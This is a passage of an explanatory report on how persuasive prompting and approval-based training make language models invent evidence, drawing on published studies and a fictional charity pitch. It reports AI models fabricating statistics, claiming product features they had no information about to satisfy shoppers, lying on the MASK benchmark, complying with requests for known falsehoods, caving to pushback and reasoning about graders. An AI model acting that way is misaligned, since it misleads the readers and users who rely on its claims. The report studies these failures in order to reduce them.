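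A larger number of claims would produce more errors even if accuracy stayed the same. At its usual 78% accuracy, the March 2025 GPT-4o would have made about six errors in 28 claims, but it made more than ten. The information prompt led it to make about 18 more claims and 8.5 more errors, so nearly half of the extra claims were wrong, compared with 22% of its claims under other prompts. The share of extra claims that were wrong was over 70% for Grok-3 but only about 17% for the August 2024 GPT-4o. This calculation assumes that the prompt added claims without changing the ones the model would have made anyway. That can't be quite right, but the pattern is strong enough to hold even if the assumption is somewhat off.

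David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts fabricating (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The figures for the extra claims fit this explanation well. The wording of the prompt suggests a second cause, since it asked for information that the user was unlikely to know, which steers a model towards the rare facts it is most likely to get wrong. The experiment can't separate the two causes, because the same prompt asked for more facts and for less familiar ones.

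The participants didn't notice the difference. After each conversation, they rated how much they agreed that they had learned a lot. For Grok-3, the average rating rose from 66 to 75 under the information prompt, while the share of accurate claims fell from 73% to 45%. A funder who reads a pitch with a statistic in every sentence may well feel better informed too.

### The most persuasive set-up

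To estimate what a determined campaigner could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of chatbot, prompt, training and personal tailoring would persuade best, and then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 points across all conditions. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The expected number of errors per conversation is therefore

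22.5 × 0.300 ≈ 6.8 in the most persuasive set-up

5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 on average

The most persuasive conversations had four times as many claims as the average conversation and more than seven times as many errors. An earlier version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reported 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, which gives 6.6 errors, so readers may come across either set of figures.

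The set-up was chosen only for persuasiveness, and it produced this result without anyone asking for falsehoods. A client who keeps whichever draft sounds most convincing is doing something similar on a small scale.

### Training a model to persuade

The team also tried training models to be more persuasive. One method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 of their earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

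With two sizes of the open model Llama 3.1, using a reward model to select replies for persuasiveness added 2.32 points of persuasion and about one claim per conversation. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The drop is small, but unlike the effect of the information prompt, it can't be explained by a request for more facts, because the reward model chose between replies to the same prompt. Selecting for persuasiveness was enough to favour replies with more claims and slightly lower accuracy.

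A second method, which trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points and hardly changed persuasion. One likely reason for the higher accuracy is that most of the conversations available to copy came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, which was more accurate than Llama. Whether training on persuasive material makes a model less truthful depends on what the material is like.

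The largest difference came from training done by OpenAI rather than the researchers. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025. The two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. The table suggests that this happened because the later version made more claims. Even without the information prompt, which asks for many claims, it made about three times as many as the August version. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, but developers often train models on users' approval, and users may well approve of answers that are full of facts.

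This makes it risky to assume that a newer or bigger assistant will be more careful. Accuracy rose with size among the open models that the team trained in the same way, from 40% for the smallest to 74% for the largest, but not among the commercial models. In the second experiment, about 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older. GPT-3.5 is also notorious for fake references, so a model can be poor at producing a bibliography and still be fairly accurate in an argument, perhaps because it makes safer claims.

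### Whether the errors do the persuading

So far, two explanations fit. False claims might be persuasive in themselves, since a model that can invent evidence can always invent exactly what the argument needs. Or the number of claims might be what persuades people, with errors as a by-product. Editing the false claims out of a pitch would weaken it if the first explanation is right, but would make little difference if the second is.

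Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second and offer two pieces of evidence. The first is an experiment with the larger Llama model. Some participants talked to a version with the ordinary information prompt, and others to a version that was allowed to make up evidence, data and research findings whenever this would persuade better than the truth. The version allowed to fabricate made more inaccurate claims but was not more persuasive. Its estimated effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

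This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because permission to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points. At ten claims per conversation, that is about one additional false claim in every four conversations, too few to expect a visible effect on opinion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that AIs persuade equally well when they lie and when they tell the truth. If that statement rests on this comparison, it goes too far, because the two versions made false claims at nearly the same rate. Testing whether lies persuade would require comparing an accurate model with a very inaccurate one that makes the same number of claims.

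A model told to present research findings was almost as inaccurate as one told to make them up, even though only the second instruction asked for dishonesty. A fact-checker would have had trouble telling the resulting conversations apart.

The second piece of evidence is statistical. For every condition in the experiments, the team fitted an equation of the form

change in opinion = a × (number of claims) + b × (number of inaccurate claims) + a constant

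Additional inaccurate claims were not associated with significantly more persuasion than additional accurate ones in any of the experiments. In the third, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with about 0.01 points more. In the second, the figures were 0.49 and 0.14, although the true difference could have been zero.

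These comparisons are between averages, and a weak model may be both inaccurate and unpersuasive for unrelated reasons. That probably explains why b was an implausible −3.45 in one set of conversations in the first experiment, which included some very small models. The third experiment is the better guide because it used only strong commercial models. In that experiment, Grok-3 made more claims under the information prompt than any other model, and more than half of them were inaccurate. But it moved opinion by only 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o each moved it by more than 15.

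On balance, the by-product explanation looks right, mostly because of the third experiment. Removing the false claims from a draft probably makes it only slightly less persuasive. However, the participants had no particular reason to look anything up. A funder who checks one figure and finds it false will presumably trust the rest of the pitch less, and the experiments did not measure that loss of trust.

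### When the conclusion decides the accuracy

A companion study by Lin and colleagues, which *Nature* published at the same time, used real elections. According to Waldron, two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 people before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 before Poland's presidential election that year. In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

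The instructions in Lin and colleagues' study were more responsible than the information prompt. Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots had to remain respectful and stick to facts. Lin and colleagues validated an AI model against professional fact-checkers, then used it to check thousands of statements. Most were accurate. But in all three countries, and with different language models, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

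The AI checker may have had a political slant, so the team also asked politically balanced groups of ordinary people to judge the claims, and the result held. Gordon Pennycook, another senior researcher on the study, points out that it matches repeated findings about social media, where right-leaning users pass on more inaccurate claims than left-leaning ones. If models learn their arguments from what each side has written, they may learn each side's errors too. Vargiu and Nai describe the problem more generally, as an imbalance in the models' knowledge.

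The political finding is specific to these candidates and models. The general lesson for a pitch is that accuracy can change with the assigned conclusion, even when the job and instructions stay the same. A plausible explanation is that a model argues more accurately when it has learned plenty of accurate material that supports the conclusion. A pitch for vaccinating children against measles can draw on decades of trials, but hardly any evidence exists that the particular evening classes in Tollbridge's pitch work. Telling the assistant to stick to the facts should help somewhat, but it doesn't supply any facts, and it did not prevent the errors in Lin and colleagues' study.

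A writer can't avoid the problem by leaving out evidence either. Politeness and evidence were the chatbots' most common tactics, and when the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Because claims make the text persuasive, both the client and the assistant have a strong reason to add more of them.

Accuracy scores also don't account for omissions, which Rand warns can make an argument misleading even when its claims are accurate. If Tollbridge's pitch cited the one trial in which such classes helped and ignored four in which they didn't, every claim in it could still score 100.

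### From a conversation to a pitch

A pitch differs from a political chat in several ways, and some of them make the results above less relevant than they first appear.

A claim can be inaccurate without being invented. The checker gave low scores to claims that were false for any reason, so an outdated unemployment rate or an American figure in an argument about Britain would count alongside a made-up survey. The checker would also have missed some inventions, because a made-up figure that happened to be close to the truth would have passed. A web search could not have settled whether a figure like Tollbridge's 31% was true. The share of inaccurate claims could therefore be higher or lower than the share of invented ones. The two probably rise together, since a model that runs out of true facts is likely to invent others.

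The exact percentages are also the least reliable part of the study, so "62% accurate" shouldn't be read as a fixed property of GPT-4o. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5's claims were 56% accurate in the second experiment and 72% accurate in the third. Both experiments used the same set of political statements, and the gap is too wide to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The drop within each experiment was similar, at 15 points and 10 points, so it is safe to conclude that asking for many facts lowered accuracy noticeably.

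A more serious limitation is that every prompt asked for persuasion. Even the basic one told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and the team did not fact-check the control group's chats about cats and iPhones. The experiments therefore show that asking for a lot of evidence makes a persuasive text less accurate, but not how much less accurate a persuasive text is than a neutral one on the same subject. The reward-model result comes closest to isolating the effect of persuasion itself, and the effect there was only about two points.

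The request for evidence may cause most of the invented figures and sources, and the request to persuade may matter little. If so, a neutral research summary would also be at risk if the client asked for as many statistics as possible. Davis and Mahmoud's small experiment with citation rules also suggests this. To separate the two effects, a researcher could run the fact-sheet test from the previous section with four versions of one brief: neutral or persuasive, each with or without a demand for plenty of evidence.

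The format also differs, because the participants had a conversation, whereas a funder reads a finished text. For comparison, the team tested some 200-word persuasive messages, which were about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation with the same model. However, the fact-checking covered the conversations, so the accuracy figures are not direct evidence about written messages.

A short pitch might be more accurate than a chat because in a chat the user keeps objecting, and the model has to find something new to say each time. A pitch may need only a dozen claims, and a model might have that many good ones. But if a client sends back three drafts and asks for a stronger case each time, the model again has to keep finding new things to say.

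A pitch's subject probably also makes it more prone to error than the political statements. Those concerned national issues such as immigration, tax and the health service, on which governments, newspapers and universities have published a huge number of true facts, yet the models seemed to run short after ten or twenty claims. Almost nobody has written about Tollbridge Readers. If errors begin when the true facts run out, an assistant writing for a small charity could reach that point in the second sentence. None of the experiments tested a subject this obscure, but this prediction follows from Rand's explanation and from what Kalai and colleagues showed about rare facts.

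Readers' expectations are less of a problem for the comparison. Nature Asia notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to persuade them, just as a funder knows a pitch will. A funder may not know that an AI drafted the text, but that seems to make little difference. Waldron describes a third study by Rand, Pennycook and colleagues, in which a chatbot's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments themselves were persuasive, so they should also persuade under a charity director's name.

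The last difference is the age of the models. All those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, and several commercial generations have replaced them. Findings about language models go out of date quickly, as Queen and Zou showed, so the percentages in the table aren't reliable estimates for a current assistant. The direction of the effect may last longer than its size. Assistants that search the web can find many more true facts, so they should take longer to run out, at least on subjects that other people have written about. But the newer of the two GPT-4o versions was less accurate because it tended to make more claims, and better knowledge doesn't necessarily change that. A client can get some idea of whether their own assistant has this habit by asking for the same pitch with and without the words "plenty of evidence" and counting the claims in each that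 nobody at the charity can source.

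## How training for approval, sales and votes affects truthfulness

A language model can learn to overstate its case without being asked to. In post-training, people or other models compare its answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the judges like a strong case and can't check it, an invented figure helps an answer win. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was a mild example, which lowered political chatbots' accuracy by about two points. Other researchers have trained models directly on sales, votes and user satisfaction, and some found much worse effects on truthfulness.

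### Two sentences and a rater

Suppose a model drafts two versions of a sentence for Tollbridge's pitch, and a rater marks each out of ten for how likely it is to win a grant. The marks in this example are invented.

| Candidate sentence | Rater sees only the pitch | Rater also sees Tollbridge's records |
|---|---|---|
| "Thirty-one people finished the spring course, and we have not yet tested what they learned." | 5 | 6 |
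| "Our learners were 31% better at spotting an invented source by the end of the spring course." | 8 | 0 |

The rater in the middle column is being reasonable. A measured result is a better reason to fund a charity than an attendance count, so the second sentence deserves the higher mark if it's true. But the model is trained only on the marks, which don't show whether the sentence is true.

One simple training method has the model write two candidates, keeps the one the rater prefers, and trains the model to imitate it. Let p be the share of drafts that contain the invented result, and q the chance that the rater prefers the invented sentence to the honest one. If the model imitates perfectly, the share after one round is

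new p = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts contain the invention, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. If the rater always prefers the invention (q = 1), the share of drafts containing it rises from 10% to 19% after one round, 34% after two and 97% after five.

In each round, the share of drafts containing the invention, p, changes by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), where q is how often the rater prefers the invention to the alternative. The invention therefore spreads whenever the rater prefers it more than half the time. A rater who looks up some of the figures, rejects the false ones and otherwise picks the stronger sentence would have to look up half the figures just to stop the invention spreading. Fewer checks could be enough if each invention caught carried a heavy penalty. If p is zero, there is nothing to reinforce, but language models sometimes invent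 results before anyone trains them to persuade.

### Selling to simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran one round of nearly this procedure on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and keep to the source.

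GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two versions of a text, commented on them and chose one, without seeing the source. The researchers then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments, which contain more information about why a pitch won.

El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models write about 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to compare each text with its source. These are the results for text feedback:

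| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Texts flagged as false or misleading, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

In a pitch for a protective Garmin watch case, the untrained model didn't mention what the case was made of. After the simpler training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it advertised soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentions. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, a model trained with text feedback gave the number of deaths as 80, but the news article had reported at least 78. Either detail would be easy to miss, because silicone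 is a common material for a watch case and 80 is close to 78.

In the paper's abstract, a "6.3% increase in sales" means that simulated customers, who made no purchases, chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. The abstract pairs this gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but that rise came from a different training method. The method that gained 6.3 points raised deception by 5.7%. The abstract's election figures come from two different models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

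The 14.0% increase is also fragile, since it amounts to about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. The researchers ran the GPT-4o check three times, and two of the runs flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the remaining run. The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable, since the count rose from about 17 posts to 49 and all three runs agreed closely.

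An obvious weakness of the experiment is that its readers were simulated, and El and Zou examined this in two ways. In one test, they showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. So at least in sales, training on simulated customers produced text that real people preferred. But these people couldn't check the descriptions either. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

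Second, they repeated the training with characters defined by age, income and similar details instead of biographies. The models again won more often, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and on social media it rose in only one of four cases. So whether training for approval increases falsehood depends a good deal on what the audience approves of. Llama's result in the last row of the table fits this, since the model became both more popular and more accurate.

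The AI checker is harder to assess. It agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but that sample is too small to show whether it wrongly flags one honest pitch in a hundred, which would produce about ten false alarms in 1,024 pitches. False alarms would mostly cancel out in a comparison of pitches written before and after training, unless the trained models' more boastful style triggers more of them.

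### When the model has no information

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger effect. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. This differs from lying because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it.

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues had an AI assistant help a shopper choose between three products. The shopper wanted a certain feature, such as 5G on a phone, but could see only the prices. In the assistant's information about the cheapest product, the feature was listed as present, listed as absent, or not mentioned. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on ratings of its answers. The ratings here measured the user's immediate satisfaction.

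| What the assistant's information said about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row matters most for invented figures. Before training, the assistant usually admitted that it had no information. Afterwards it admitted this less than 10% of the time, and mostly told shoppers what they wanted to hear. Tollbridge's 31% is the same kind of claim, because the assistant has no test result and the funder would like one. Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of the trained model's responses got the top rating.

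The training might simply have confused the model about the products. To test this, Liang and colleagues also put a multiple-choice question to the model about each statement, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and what it claimed to the user. A model whose claims follow its beliefs scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, because its claims depend on its beliefs too, only in reverse. A model that makes claims regardless of its beliefs scores near 1. Training raised the index by 0.285, while the beliefs themselves stayed about as accurate as before. The model had mostly stopped reporting them.

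Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of bullshit in the answers. In a pitch for Tollbridge, they might look like this:

- Empty rhetoric: "Our classes light a spark that never goes out."
- Weasel words: "Research suggests that many learners may benefit."
- Paltering, which means misleading with true statements: "Everyone who answered our survey would recommend the course", when two people answered.
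- Unverified claims: "Our classes stop people sharing false stories."

In the shopping test, training increased unverified claims, which include invented figures, by 55.6% and paltering by 57.8%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, all four kinds rose by only about 8% to 10%. The shopping test was designed to make honesty conflict with satisfying the customer, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

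After training, paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, harmed shoppers the most. It reduced the value of the shopper's eventual choice by 0.89 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.49 before training. The reduction from an unverified claim went from 0.58 to 0.53. A pitch could therefore still mislead its reader badly after an editor deletes every invented number.

The grading of these four categories is shaky. An AI model, o3-mini, assigned the labels, which matched the majority of human judges between 70% and 90% of the time, but the judges barely agreed with each other. When at least 80% of them did agree, o3-mini matched them every time, so it seems reliable on clear cases and somewhat arbitrary on the rest. This is much less of a problem for the shopping table, because deciding whether an assistant claimed that a phone has 5G takes little judgment.

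### Asking for a statement the model believes is false

Both experiments used models far smaller than commercial assistants and trained them for a single goal. Developers of commercial models also train for honesty and measure the results. One measure they use is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to separate honesty from knowledge. A model that gives the right answer in private but the wrong one in a press release is dishonest, while one that repeats a common mistake may be honest despite being inaccurate.

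MASK first prompts the model neutrally, three times, about a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%, and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to state something else, for example by making it the author of a press statement or a grant proposal. MASK counts a different value as a lie, but not a refusal, an evasion or a vague "some people say".

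The benchmark has about 1,500 examples of six kinds. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one kind, "Fabricated Statistics", as testing whether the model invents or manipulates numerical data. This test is unusually close to what happens when a client wants a better number in a pitch.

In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Ren and colleagues again used an AI judge, whose verdicts matched manual labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150.

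Scores have since improved a great deal. Anthropic reports the share of examples in which a model did not lie, and by that measure Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored 73.4%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison with 2025 is rough because Anthropic uses only the public part of the benchmark, but a gain of this size is probably real.

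The improvement was uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt (the standing instructions an assistant gets before the user's message) called for it. In its written reasoning, the model identified these claims as false but complied on the grounds that the request was "low-harm".

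Most people would agree that another article about aliens and pyramids does little damage. A model might treat a flattering, invented percentage in a small charity's pitch as equally harmless, although a funder might give money because of it. MASK doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 would use the same excuse for invented statistics, and the examples Anthropic gives are conspiracy theories.

Mythos 5.1 mostly did better on Anthropic's other honesty measures. In about 4,100 test investigations run by other AI models, it flattered users less than earlier models did, less often claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't, and was much less likely to misreport the contents of files. The improvement with files should help if Tollbridge uploads its attendance list. On factual questions without web search, it answered more often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong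 ones.

The agency Digital Applied (2026) highlights another large gain in Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The new model's summaries of coding work were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is encouraging for research summaries, which also describe work that may have failed, though coding summaries are much easier to check because they can be compared with the code.

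MASK can miss invented results in pitches because it counts a statement as a lie only when it contradicts something the model believes. A model has no belief about whether Tollbridge's learners improved, so if it wrote 31%, the answer would be classed as "no belief", not as a lie. A model could score 100% and still invent results for every small charity that asked for a pitch. The relevant test is the middle row of the shopping table, where the assistant had no information, and MASK has no equivalent.

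### Whether the problem survives in larger models

It is fair to object that both training experiments used small models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on sales will behave like a salesman, but that doesn't imply that a much larger model will do the same when a company trains it on thousands of tasks and tests it for honesty. The MASK scores suggest that developers can counter the effect, but that size alone doesn't help.

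Liang and colleagues also tested larger models that they did not train. They told several commercial assistants to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with something to sell. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are old now, and the same doubts about AI grading apply to these results. But the conflict of interest resembles the one in a pitch, where the charity wants money and the funder wants to know whether the classes work.

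Current models still seem to consider how they will be scored. OpenAI tracks what it calls metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade or reward it, and discusses it in a section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model can reason this way and still answer truthfully, but such reasoning makes good test results harder to interpret. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

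Honesty may also compete with other goals in training. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on Anthropic's May 2026 model, describes the model as more honest across the board but somewhat less resistant to malicious instructions hidden in documents. The commentary suggests that Anthropic had removed some training on such attacks because that training encouraged dishonesty. This is an outsider's guess, but it plausibly explains why honesty scores don't rise with every release.

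Overstatement without outright falsehood seems to be harder to eliminate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, after biologists and other specialists had worked with it on difficult problems. Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited "literature with only shallow contextual relevance". No one has shown that training for approval caused these faults, but they are consistent with that explanation, because a bold claim of novelty and a long list of references both impress a reader who doesn't check them.

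Models differ too much for a general verdict on "current assistants" to be very useful. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven commercial models judge short moral stories and then pushed back on their judgments. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini reversed itself 38 percentage points more often than it did without pushback, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 25 points more often. The pushback had no effect on Claude Opus 5, even on stories where its answers had varied.

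The kind of pushback mattered as much as the model. When the user mildly questioned the judgment without stating an opinion, the increase was only about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and 4 for Sonnet 5. These were moral judgments rather than statistics, so the numbers don't carry over to pitches. But they suggest that a client can't tell how compliant an assistant is by asking "Are you sure?", because the same assistant might stand by its answer then but give way when the client says that the classes obviously work.

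## How to ask for a persuasive draft without inviting invention

A client can't change how a developer trained an assistant, but the client does write the brief. For a pitch, an op-ed or a short policy paper, a safer procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the evidence before asking for any prose.
2. Turn it into a claim list, a table that pairs each checkable claim with the passage or data that supports it.
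3. Have the assistant argue only from the list.
4. Require a marked blank wherever the argument needs a figure that the list lacks.
5. Settle the argument before polishing the style.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, none of which tested the whole procedure, and it is much stronger for some steps than for others.

### Two briefs for one pitch

Suppose Tollbridge Readers wants money to run its spring course twice more. Its director might type:

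> Write a compelling one-page pitch for our evening classes in checking online information. Use powerful statistics and research to show that the classes work.

This brief contains no statistics or research, so the model has to find every number in the pitch through a web search, recall it from training or invent it. The brief also assumes that the classes work, which nobody at Tollbridge has tested. It closely resembles the information prompt that made political chatbots less accurate.

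The director could instead spend half an hour with the charity's files (as fictional as the charity) and write:

> Write a one-page pitch asking for £4,960 for two more runs of our evening course in checking online information. Use only these facts. (1) 34 people started the spring course and 31 finished it (attendance register). (2) The course cost £2,480 (spring accounts). (3) 19 people are waiting for a place (sign-up form, 1 September). We have not tested what people learned. Do not add any other figure, study or quotation. Where the argument needs one, write [NEEDED: what it would show].

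An honest draft can be persuasive with only three facts. The completion rate is 31 out of 34, or 91%, and the course cost £80 for each person who finished. A cheap course that nearly everyone completes, with a waiting list for the next one, is a decent case for a small grant.

A draft can still misstate the facts supplied for it. "91% of learners finished" can become "a 91% success rate" in the next draft, and an editor who looks up only the number may miss the change because 91% is in the register.

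### Why the evidence comes first

Many people get a draft first and look for sources afterwards. A draft does show which facts the argument needs, but an editor who looks for a source to fit a sentence already written can easily end up citing one that doesn't support it.

A better reason to start with the evidence comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot, which argued either for the theory or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. An automated fact-checker with web access also scored the chatbot's claims from 0 to 100, and the team counted anything below 40 as false. These are the results for GPT-4o:

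| Set-up | False claims, arguing for the theory | False claims, arguing against it | Rise in belief, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard model, free to invent evidence | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard model, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

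In the middle row, the model was allowed to invent whichever side it took, but its claims were false about five times as often when it argued for the theories. The fact-checker rated 91% of those theories false. As with the election chatbots, the most likely explanation is that one side had more true material to use. The model's safety training probably contributed too, since the gap narrowed when the safeguards were removed, though claims for the theories were still false more than twice as often.

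The charity's own files are the main source of true material about Tollbridge's classes, and an assistant can't use them if it hasn't seen them.

### The claim list

With the files collected, the director could upload the whole folder and let the assistant pick out what it needs. For hundreds of pages there may be no practical alternative, but for a one-page pitch a list is safer, because someone at the charity has to decide what each document shows:

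| Claim | Support | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of the 34 people who started the course finished it | Attendance register | Whether anyone learned anything |
| The course cost £2,480 | Spring accounts | The value of volunteers' time |
| 19 people are waiting for a place | Sign-up form, 1 September | How many will turn up |

The last column takes the most thought and prevents the most trouble. It keeps a 91% completion rate from being reported as a 91% success rate. The reasons for using a list instead of a folder are mostly practical, since none of the experiments here compared the two. A list has failed if the support column is empty or contains only another AI assistant's summary.

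### Telling the assistant to stick to it

For the bottom row of the conspiracy table, Costello and colleagues withdrew GPT-4o's permission to invent and told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. The share of false claims it made when arguing for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. It still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

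The instruction made the model much less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories, but not detectably less persuasive when it argued against them. This suggests that people arguing for something true may be able to use the instruction without losing much persuasiveness.

The model was less persuasive partly because it sometimes didn't argue for the side it was assigned. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. A client will be annoyed if a pitch keeps raising objections, but this may mean that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which is better to learn before a funder reads the pitch.

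Costello and colleagues withdrew one instruction and added another at the same time, so we can't tell from their experiment which change mattered. Permission to fabricate made little difference to accuracy in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that the new requirement accounted for most of the effect here, though that comparison used a different model. Costello and colleagues also call this part of their study exploratory and didn't register it in advance.

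A general instruction to be accurate also does not prevent all errors. Even in the best cell of the table, 4.0% of claims were false. At that rate, a pitch with 12 claims would have a 39% chance of containing at least one false claim, if errors are independent.

When GPT-4o argued against the theories, the instruction only reduced the share of false claims from 4.5% to 4.0%. This makes sense if the remaining errors are honest mistakes. "Use only these facts" requires less judgment than "be accurate", and the client can see at once when the assistant has disobeyed, because the draft contains a number that isn't on the list and can't be calculated from it.

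Neither instruction stops a model from misleading people with true statements. Under the truthfulness instruction, the chatbot still raised belief in the theories by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Tollbridge's assistant could similarly mislead readers by putting the completion rate right after a sentence about the harm false health stories cause, which would imply that the course prevents that harm.

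The choice of assistant also matters. In a further study, Costello and colleagues told four leading models of the time that they could invent evidence and asked them to argue for conspiracy theories. The share of false claims was 3.6% for GPT-5.2, 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's share was low mainly because it usually argued against the theory or refused. The request was extreme, and newer models have since replaced all four. But clients who ask for "plausible placeholder statistics" are giving a milder form of the same permission, and most of these models would probably have supplied them.

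### Blanks instead of placeholders

A placeholder figure looks like a finished one, so if the director asks for a rough number and forgets to replace it, it goes to the funder. Nobody will mistake a note such as "[NEEDED: share of learners who did better on a test]" for a result, and searching for the word NEEDED finds every gap. The charity can also use these notes to decide what to measure next term. Cutting the sentence is just as honest, but then nobody learns that the argument was missing evidence.

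Models don't always leave a blank when asked to. Niimi's instruction to leave uncertain fields empty didn't stop GPT-4.1 from inventing references, and the penalties in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment didn't make models decline often enough. Both tests asked for facts one at a time. A model may be more likely to put a bracket in the middle of a pitch than to answer "I don't know", because it can continue with the next sentence, but this is a guess.

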